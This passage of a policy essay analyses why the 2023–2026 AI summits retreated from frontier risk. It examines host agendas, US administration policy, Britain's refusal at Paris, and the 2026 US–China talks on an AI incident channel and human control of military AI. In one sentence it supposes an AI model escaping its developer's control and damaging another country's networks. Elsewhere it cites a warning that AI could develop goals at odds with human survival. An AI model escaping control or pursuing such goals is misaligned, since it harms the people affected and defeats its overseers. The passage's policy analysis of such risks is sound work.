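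The warning deserves some weight because Velasco and colleagues wrote it before the event and could not have fitted it to the result. But they already knew that France had added tracks on work, innovation and culture, so they could see part of the drift. They also blamed a crowded calendar more than any host's desire for investment, and they thought the flexible model had "worked well so far". More importantly, a correct forecast favours one theory over another only if the other theory predicted something different, and anyone who believed that governments do not want limits would also have expected Paris to drop them.

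The memo's more distinctive claim is that a summit's focus follows its host. If so, frontier risk should return to the agenda under a host that cares about it. France and India both wanted to talk about growth, so two summits in a row have moved in the direction that both theories predict. Switzerland, the 2027 host, has already chosen its own theme, the international law of AI, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

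### Waiting for the mood to pass, or going elsewhere

Wildeford, writing in the week of the Paris summit, thought people were reading too much into it. He argued that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022, and he expected it to change again in 2026. In his view, people overcorrect after a sudden change of mood by giving the latest event too much weight. He compared this to COVID-19, when early dismissal gave way to predictions that society would never be the same, and both proved wrong.

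Wildeford was also glad that the US and the UK had refused to sign, because he thought the statement was mostly platitudes and omitted the risks of misuse and loss of control that France had acknowledged at Bletchley. By this reasoning, the refusals lost nothing of value, though he regretted that a badly chosen text had split the countries involved. His argument fits the UK's refusal better than the US's, since the UK also thought the text too weak. If the Times was right about what the US wanted removed, the US helped cause the weakness he objected to.

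Leicht's forecast has held up fairly well. He expected India to repeat France's mistakes, which it did, and by the summer of 2026 heads of government were again discussing the dangers of frontier models. But this offers limited reassurance to anyone who wants a treaty, because if the mood changes every year, a five-year negotiation has to survive several changes. That was one of Leicht's reasons for pessimism.

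The two RUSI commentaries propose ways to take the subject outside the summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back to safety. He thought putting extreme risk, economic growth and social harms on one agenda would set their advocates against each other and weaken the results for all of them. He wanted separate channels for security risks, staffed by technical and security experts. The British and American safety institutes would test models together and later bring in allies, and a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might help connect them with China. He expected Washington to object less to a narrow agenda, because it would not require regulation across the whole economy. He also thought cooperation might begin with keeping powerful models away from criminals, since no leading country wants criminals to have them.

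Campos and Touzet would try the two-track summit first and, if that failed, suggested a new forum inspired by the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology. Governments sent technical specialists to Geneva to share knowledge about civilian uses, and Campos and Touzet credit the meeting with helping to create a forum for nuclear governance in the middle of the Cold War. It's an odd precedent for critics of Paris to choose, because the Geneva conference also opened with the benefits of a technology. If it succeeded, an optimistic theme cannot be why Paris failed. The guest list is a more likely cause, since specialists have more to discuss with each other than presidents and investors do.

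Chatham House prefers smaller meetings, an approach it calls "splintering to scale", in which experts and regional groups work out solutions that large gatherings adopt later. Torchio disagrees and thinks the summits are still the best hope for international coordination. Nobody in this debate explains how a new forum would get from shared testing and standards to a binding cap. Even a smaller forum would still need Washington and Beijing, as Chatham House concedes.

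### Whether governments wanted a weak forum

That concession leads to the main objection to the venue view, which is that governments design the forums they meet in. When they want binding rules, they give negotiators a mandate, fund a secretariat and set a deadline, whereas a summit that ends in a statement lets them look concerned without committing to much. If they held the AI summits for that reason, the same reluctance produced both the weak design and the retreat. Moving the talks would then achieve nothing, because governments would either make the new forum just as weak or stay away.

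A good deal of evidence supports this. Velasco and colleagues themselves say that sustained political will matters more than any institutional design. Their proposed repairs were also cheap, since a core team of officials would cost almost nothing compared with the sums announced in Paris and New Delhi. Yet in July 2026, seventeen months after the memo, an update titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the series still had informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Governments had announced hosts through 2028, which takes no power away from any host, but they had not adopted the parts of the advice that would.

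The US showed how quickly a government can build a forum for something it wants. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories. On 1 July the department invited applications for projects worth up to $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. None of the governments that signed at Seoul has done anything comparable for frontier risk.

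Still, the objection treats governments as a single actor that got what it wanted. A bad arrangement can last even when most of its members would prefer a better one. Each host benefits from controlling its own summit, each aspiring host looks forward to the same freedom, and the other governments have no procedure for overruling them. Pax Silica also rests on a non-binding declaration, so an informal text does not prove that a government is indifferent to the subject. And the 2023 summit may have had to be informal for both the US and China to attend. If so, one of them would not have come to a treaty negotiation at that time, but this does not show that it never would.

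### Telling a cause from a symptom

The two readings make different predictions about what the same governments will do when something about the forum changes.

| What changes | If the weak venue caused the retreat | If the weak venue was a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The governments meet in a smaller or better designed forum | They go further on frontier risk than they did in Paris | They go no further |
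| Somebody offers a cheap repair to the summits | Most governments accept it | They ignore it, or take only the parts that cost them no control |
| A host wants frontier risk back on the agenda | The subject returns, and the old commitments with it | The subject returns, and governments dilute the text |

No host since Seoul has tried the easy repair of restoring the old agenda. So far, that favours the view that the summits' retreat is a symptom of governments' reluctance to accept limits, though hosts had their own reasons to resist. A smaller forum has had a partial trial. France hosted the G7 at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit, with Macron again in charge but a handful of governments instead of a hundred.

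Frontier risk did return to the leaders' agenda at the G7. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session on access to frontier models and the threats these might pose to national security, according to the G7 Research Group. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that such models could be dangerous, Newsday reported. The leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Paris statement had also covered AI's effects on jobs, but it did not use the word "frontier".

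The G7 meeting produced no binding commitments, and several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, although officials had updated its reporting framework for AI developers just the month before. The most ambitious idea, a new international forum to set standards for advanced models, came from Sam Altman, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Much of the governments' interest was in obtaining the technology. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, a week after the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest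 models.

That ban is one reason to doubt that the size of the meeting made the difference. The leaders had an urgent dispute about frontier models and would probably have discussed it in any format. The G7's record is another reason. Kraus found that its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". The same small group dropped the subject one year and took it up the next, so events, or the host, are a likelier explanation than the group's size.

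Évian tested the size of the group more than its design. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, and its support team changes with each presidency, so it shares some of the weaknesses that Velasco and colleagues wanted to repair. Nobody has yet tried their two-track model. China is also not a G7 member, and the US would have little reason to accept a cap on frontier AI that left China out. A better test needs either direct talks between the US and China or a body whose members have a mandate to write binding law.

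## The view that one US administration caused the retreat

A third explanation, the administration view, is that the retreat reflects the policy of Donald Trump's second administration, which took office on 20 January 2025. On this view, the retreat is weak evidence about other governments or about summits.

The case for this view rests mainly on timing. Under Joe Biden, the US signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. Donald Trump won the election of 5 November 2024 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office. Three weeks later the US refused to sign the Paris declaration, and a year after that its delegation told the New Delhi summit that the US rejected global governance of AI. No other major participant changed its position so quickly or openly.

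One government could also have influenced the rest. Soon after the Paris summit, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, described a "Trump factor" in *Expert Comment*. They thought Washington was pulling EU rules towards American ones by staying out of joint efforts and threatening tariffs, whereas scholars had expected EU rules to influence American regulation. They pointed to the EU's withdrawal of its AI liability directive, which American businesses had criticised, and to Macron's hints that he wanted simpler rules. If they and Kraus are right about American influence, a dozen governments changed course because of one election, and another election could undo much of the damage.

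### What Vance and Kratsios said

Vance opened his speech in Paris on 11 February 2025 by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the US as their partner; excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and AI would make American workers more productive without replacing them. He said that power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not.

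Other parts of the speech are less hostile to international rules than its reputation suggests. Vance called for international regulatory regimes that foster AI instead of strangling it, so he did not object to all of them. He also promised to work with allies to keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He evidently thought some AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he wanted to keep it from adversaries and proposed no agreement under which both sides would hold back.

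Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, took a harder line in New Delhi. In his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said the administration had "now said many times" that it rejected global governance. He argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, and said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protected incumbents and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades.

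Kratsios did support some rules at home. He wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property, and he favoured regulation sector by sector. None of these measures would limit the training of frontier models.

His comments on the summits themselves also don't fit the administration view very well. He welcomed the progression from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic", because too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, still had an atmosphere of fear. If his own government had engineered the change, one might expect him to have claimed more credit for it.

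### What France had settled before the election

Most of the Paris agenda was in place by the summer of 2024. If the new administration caused the retreat, the agenda should have changed only after the American election, or at least after Trump's victory looked likely.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, ran the preparations for the summit. On 19 July 2024, almost four months before the US election, she recorded an interview in Washington for the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). The summit already had its new name. Asked whether the name was changed to include everyone, Bouverot said that talk of safety tends to focus on the risks and makes people defensive. She chose "action" because people would want to see results after two summits. She named AI in the public interest as the most important track, and said France was also working on the future of work. She doubted that a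 summit about red teaming (testing models by attacking them) or frontier models would mean anything to ordinary citizens, and wanted to show them what AI could do about cancer, education and climate change.

Bouverot also said that France did not want "any further voluntary commitments". It would take stock of the existing ones and try to turn them into technical standards, with companies publishing how they measured up. This was arguably a better plan than collecting more promises, but it meant that the host had decided, while Biden was still in office, not to build on the Seoul commitments by adding new ones. Her only comment on the American election was that nobody knew the result.

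Five days later, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment reported in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024) that France had "deprioritized" the risks of frontier AI. Pouget traced this to a French commission on AI, co-chaired by Bouverot, which reported to Macron in March 2024. The commission largely dismissed the risks as hype. It suspected that talk of danger served to justify barriers to entry that would protect dominant companies, most of them American. One of Biden's rules required American cloud providers to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign AI development and help economic espionage.

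So France began to move away from frontier risk while the US was promoting the subject, partly because the US was promoting it. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if one US administration had caused the retreat. Vance complained in Paris that incumbents ask for safety rules to protect themselves, but the French commission had made the same complaint 11 months earlier.

The commission's report, which the French government published, proposed a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems. The French position combined doubts about extreme risks with enthusiasm for global governance. The Trump administration shared those doubts but rejected global governance.

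The five workstreams also predate the election, although the evidence for their exact starting date is weaker. The Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note from France to EU ministers dated 26 November 2024, says that groups had been working "since June" on five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and governance. France wrote this three weeks after the election, so it may have made the earlier work look more orderly than it was, but other documents support its account. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) says that contact groups with more than 800 participants met regularly from the summer of 2024. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who co-chaired the governance group, wrote that it had met for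 seven months and included 29 states. *AI and Democracy*, which announced a public consultation in partnership with the French presidency, invited contributions to the "AI Action Summit" from 18 September.

By November, France had three main deliverables in mind, on inclusive AI, sustainable AI, and clearer and more inclusive global governance. The note to ministers lists malicious use, misinformation and bias among AI's risks, but it leaves out the loss of human control and has nothing on risk thresholds.

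South Korea had made a smaller move in the same direction even earlier, at the May 2024 Seoul summit, in which the Biden administration took part. As Pouget noted, the summit dropped "safety" from its name and added innovation and inclusion as main themes.

France probably did not choose its summit agenda as a hedge against Trump's return. The timing would fit, since Trump had accepted the Republican nomination the day before Bouverot's interview, and a careful host would have avoided an agenda that he might wreck. But a host anxious to please him would hardly have made sustainability and inclusive global governance its main goals. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) attributes the agenda to France's wish to stay independent of the great powers, build up companies such as Mistral and attract American investors. France had tried to weaken the EU's rules on powerful models for similar reasons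 in 2023.

The timing of the Seoul thresholds also counts against the administration view. Biden was president for eight of the roughly nine months that ministers had for producing proposals, so the lack of proposals in those eight months cannot be the next administration's fault.

However, if the Times was right about what the new administration wanted left out, the administration may have affected the final wording. It still did not get everything it asked for, because the AI Action Summit statement lists "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among its priorities. France held out on sustainability, which it cared about, but either gave way on existential risk or had never intended to mention it. A different US administration might have insisted on a paragraph about frontier models, as American and British officials had at earlier summits, but it could not easily have made them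 central again to a summit that France had spent eight months organising around other things.

### India's choice of theme

The timing does not rule out the new US administration's influence on India's summit, because all the decisions about it came after that administration took office. Narendra Modi announced the New Delhi summit at the Paris summit, according to the New Delhi summit's official site, run by IndiaAI. By 25 September 2025, India had adopted three principles (people, planet and progress) and seven themes, and safety was now only one of the seven. Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) lists the themes as human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good.

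The choice of themes, more than the date, indicates that the Indian government did not take its agenda from Washington. Kratsios complained in New Delhi about "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", but his hosts had made the planet a guiding principle of the summit and inclusion a theme. In its rationale for the summit, IndiaAI warned about lost jobs, bias and rising energy use.

India also had its own reasons, which predate Trump's return. In March 2024 it told companies to get government permission before releasing untested AI models, then dropped the requirement within weeks when the industry protested. It wanted to be the first country in the Global South to host the summit series and to show that AI could serve poorer countries. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes the wider shift from safety to adoption to a desire in much of the world to share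 in AI and a fear of being shut out of it, neither of which depends on who is US president.

American influence is easier to see in the wording of the New Delhi declaration, with its repeated assurances that everything is voluntary. The day before India published it, the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that there was already a "huge consensus" and that India was trying to maximise the number of endorsements, Common Dreams reported. To do that, India needed wording that even the most reluctant government would accept. No public record shows that the US asked for the assurances, but one would expect a government that had just rejected global governance at the same summit to ask for them.

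### Why the United Kingdom refused at Paris

The British refusal matters to the view that one US administration caused the retreat, because the UK had started the summit series. If the UK refused in order to please Washington, one US election changed the behaviour of the government most committed to frontier safety. The American refusal looks less influential if the UK had its own reasons.

The British government said it did not sign the declaration because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. It agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements at Paris, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson told the BBC, adding that the decision was about Britain's own national interest.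 CSIS accepted that Britain and the US had refused "for very different reasons".

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was less convinced. He told the BBC that he could not find anything specific in the statement for the government to disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with the US. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that Britain appeared to be aligning itself strategically with the US, but also that it already preferred lighter regulation than the EU did. They offered no inside evidence for either motive.

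The UK certainly had a reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. He had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exports, and the UK had chosen not to retaliate immediately.

The UK's later conduct counts against its official explanation for refusing the Paris text. In New Delhi it endorsed a declaration with even less on national security. If the Paris text was too vague about security for the UK to sign, the New Delhi text should have been harder to accept. The difference was that the US was now signing too. Across the four summits, the UK signed the main texts whenever the US did and refused the one time the US refused.

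Four summits are not many, and the UK and the US have often agreed without either leading the other. The UK's stated concern about security was also more than an excuse, since it renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute that same week. Most likely, British officials did find the statement weak but would still have signed it if the US had, as they later signed a weaker one. If so, the administration was responsible for the missing British signature, but not for the weakness of the text, which is the actual retreat.

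### Refusing one statement and endorsing the next

The same US administration that refused to sign the Paris statement endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which surprised observers. During the New Delhi summit, Common Dreams had reported that the US would apparently not be among the countries endorsing it.

Brookings suggests that the administration may be open to non-binding cooperation while it opposes binding international rules and new international bodies. This explains how Kratsios could reject global governance in the same week that his government endorsed the declaration. It does not explain why the US did not sign the Paris statement, which was not binding either.

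The contents of the two texts explain more. The Paris signatories wanted to strengthen international cooperation "to promote coordination in international governance", take account of international frameworks, avoid market concentration and make AI sustainable. Tasioulas and colleagues matched several of these aims to complaints in Vance's speech. Vance wanted far more energy for AI, and his administration might have seen the calls for inclusivity as "ideological bias". So the US seems to accept a voluntary text if it does not point towards international governance or endorse causes that the administration dislikes. The New Delhi declaration easily met the first condition.

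The Americans also had a commercial reason not to snub the host's declaration in New Delhi, because they were trying to win customers for American AI. Kratsios announced a programme to include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, new sources of finance for buyers, and a corps of technical volunteers. He presented all this as a way for countries to gain "sovereignty" over their AI.

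None of these likely objections concerned limits on frontier models, so the refusal at Paris is mainly evidence of the administration's dislike of multilateral language.

### What the previous administration offered

The view that one US administration caused the retreat is encouraging about binding limits only if an earlier or later US government would have accepted them, and Biden's record gives little support for that.

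His administration took frontier risk seriously. It supported the British summit, founded a national AI Safety Institute and obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies. Pouget considered those commitments and the national institutes the most substantial results of the effort to draw attention to frontier risk. The executive order on AI legally required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, but it did not require any of them to stop.

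Biden's firmest limits applied to other countries. His administration restricted the export of advanced chips and, in its last days, issued the three-tier framework that Trump later repealed. These measures restrained AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, India, but the administration offered no matching limit on the United States.

Even the commitment to frontier risk was limited. On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris argued in a speech in London that harms already caused by faulty algorithms were existential for the people who suffered them. Her speech drew attention away from the subject the British hosts had chosen.

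The best test of this view is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, because it was negotiated as binding law and the Biden administration took part. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the US joined the talks as an observer. American negotiators pressed, largely successfully, for a treaty that would bind public authorities and let each country decide how to deal with private companies. The US signed the treaty in September 2024 but had not ratified it when Biden left office.

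This record shows that a US government was willing to sign a binding treaty on AI, which the current one might well refuse to do. But its negotiators used their influence to protect the companies that build frontier models, which a cap would have to restrain, from direct international obligations. The talks were about human rights rather than catastrophic risk, and China took no part, so the US could not gain a rival's restraint in return. An administration that worried about superintelligence might have bargained differently with Beijing, though Biden's never publicly proposed such a bargain.

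The administration view therefore explains why the US did not sign at Paris, probably why Britain did not either, and perhaps some of the wording at both summits. It does not explain the French agenda, the Indian themes or the failure to produce thresholds in 2024. It also offers no example of a US government that was ready for binding limits before Trump returned. A successor with Biden's views would probably bring back the voluntary work of Seoul, which would be useful but would leave the hardest step, agreeing to binding limits, to be taken.

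### A cause that ends in January 2029

The view that one administration caused the retreat is the most hopeful of the three explanations because Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. But how much hope it offers depends on when dangerous systems arrive. Sam Altman said in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. If he was right, they would exist by about early 2028, almost a year before the term ends.

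If serious talks have to wait for a new president in 2029, a treaty that then takes three years to negotiate and bring into force can only govern systems that arrive after 2032. Three years would be quick for a treaty with inspections. The next president would also have to want the treaty, and the United States has sometimes continued to reject a treaty after the president who first rejected it left office.

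If superintelligence is not expected until the 2040s, the administration's hostility would only delay binding limits. But if it is expected before 2030, this is the US government that would have to agree to them, so it matters little whether the hostility ends in 2029. It is then more useful to ask whether this administration could change its mind while still in office, and its dealings with China in 2026 are the best evidence on that.

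## What the United States and China agreed with each other in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. These meetings test the three views better than any AI summit could, because they took place without a host's agenda or a long list of signatories getting in the way. The administration that had rejected global governance in New Delhi was talking directly to the only other country whose agreement is essential to a limit on frontier AI.

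The two governments published separate accounts, and these overlap less than the headlines suggested.

### Beijing, May

When Trump arrived in Beijing, the two governments had not held official talks on AI for two years. The Biden administration had held one round, in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the change of administration. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the talks for the US, and the Foreign Ministry led them for China. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima later in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached so far.

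The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, opens by mentioning a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and greater confidence for businesses and consumers. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no topics or date for the dialogue.

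Unofficial accounts were more specific. The Wire China reported that both teams had shown interest in AI "guardrails" and that, according to US media, the leaders were due to discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed the list. If it is accurate, two of the three topics resemble the dangers that ministers described at Seoul and that the Paris and New Delhi texts left out.

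The choice of negotiators was less promising for limits on AI. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters, the two countries' trade teams were now coordinating the AI talks. The analysis described this as practical, because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, but predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade-related matters such as export controls. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted after the visit saw only "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

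### Washington, September

The first AI talks under Trump took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement on 24 September. The ministry said the two sides had reached consensus on several trade subjects, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but it said nothing about AI except that the dialogue had taken place.

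Xi was by then in Washington on a state visit. Public worry about AI had grown that month. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman had scaled back development at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump was unmoved, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

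The summit nevertheless produced the best-documented AI agreement of the year. The White House published its text on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which match almost word for word, so officials evidently negotiated the wording together. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

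The texts also differ in what they call the technology. The White House used "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean systems far beyond human ability. It also said that both sides had agreed to use the term. But China's text uses "AI" throughout, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about later American claims of agreement.

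An incident channel could be useful, though it restricts nobody. If a model escaped its developer's control in one country and damaged computer networks in the other, a quick warning might keep the victim from mistaking the accident for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

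The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS saw no major breakthrough at the summit, but analysts told it the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. China's government was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

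### Shenzhen, November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between "our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observed that none of this included a commitment to slow AI development.

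Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces the short record published by China's state news agency. Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The record mentions an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no guardrails on AI, no rule for its military use and no limit on its development.

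On 19 November, Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting that the US opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported. But on 20 November, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted in jacquesthibs' LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

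These statements are compatible, because a government can refuse rules made by a world body and still make an arrangement with one rival. Trump also did not say what the "guardrails" would be, and the word might mean no more than shared testing practices. Still, his language had shifted, since eight weeks earlier he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

Bessent went further the same day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes more than one version of the rule. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that "no major military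 operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. He did not specify in any of them whether a person must approve each strike or only start the operation.

If the agreement is real, it extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations. But no published text appears to contain it, and it is absent from the Chinese record. Chinese accounts of such meetings are selective, and the rule fits Xi's demand for human control, so there is no particular reason to think China would disown it. Bessent may also have turned a general remark about human control into a specific agreement. Until both governments write it down in the same words, as they did with the incident channel, it is weaker evidence than the September texts. Even if confirmed, it would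 restrict what armies do with AI but not what companies train.

It is unclear whether the follow-up exchange promised for November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due, and neither government appears to have announced them since. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would itself advance the dialogue, so officials may be counting the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. Experts may also have met without publicity. But China's Commerce Ministry announced the September round soon after it ended, and the lack of an announcement this time suggests the talks were delayed.

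### The chip controls of the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent the use of chips they are not allowed to buy. After the trip, Bessent said that "remote access has been curtailed". The most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called the company's second tier. China was ordering few of them as it tried to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind".

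Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two presidents held hands and hugged briefly while the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the détente.

Bessent saw no contradiction. He said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His position is coherent, and it shows that the administration prefers restraints that apply only to China. Export controls slow China's development of frontier AI without slowing America's, whereas a treaty would slow both and require inspections. As long as the administration believes that export controls work and that China's chip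 industry is years behind, it has little reason to accept limits on American AI in exchange for limits on China's.

This could change if China closes the gap in chips, because export controls would then restrain it less and the US would gain more from an agreement. The November measures might also help a later agreement by accident. Enforcing them requires finding out who is using large numbers of chips in other countries' data centres, and enforcing a cap on computing power would require much the same information.

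### China's position

China's public statements on AI risk in 2026 were more consistent than America's. In Washington in September, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI under human control, and he repeated the point about control in Shenzhen. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the US, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Xiao, a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argued the same month in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

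Some of this reflects Chinese diplomacy more than concern about AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the 2024 talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had with talks on climate, while the US treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government trying to stabilise the relationship would speak warmly of AI cooperation whatever it thought about the dangers.

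An article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is harder to dismiss in this way because the journal is written mainly for the party's own officials. Four days before Trump spoke of joint guardrails, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

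There are reasons not to make too much of the article. As jacquesthibs noted, some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Most importantly for a treaty, the article does not call for slowing down, and Chinese companies are not slowing down either. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies now seemed to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

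China also objects when Americans propose to slow AI on American terms. In his September essay, Amodei argued that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but also that the US should slow China's progress and keep its chip controls. The Chinese Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

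Leicht objected to a pause because the US would lose its lead. Beijing suspects that American proposals to slow down are meant to preserve that lead. Both fears can be reasonable, because a short pause with chip controls still in place would favour the US, while a long one would favour China. Neither government has published anything about the 2026 talks that addresses how long a pause would last or whether the controls would continue during it.

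"Human control" leaves all of this open. A government can sincerely affirm the principle and still train the largest model it can afford, as long as it believes it can control it. The phrase would imply a limit only if both governments also accepted that some systems could not be controlled and agreed on how to recognise them.

### What each view can claim

Part of this record supports the venue view, which predicts that a change of setting will bring a change of subject. In February, the US and China endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". Three months later they agreed to hold talks on AI, and seven months later they had a written agreement on AI incidents.

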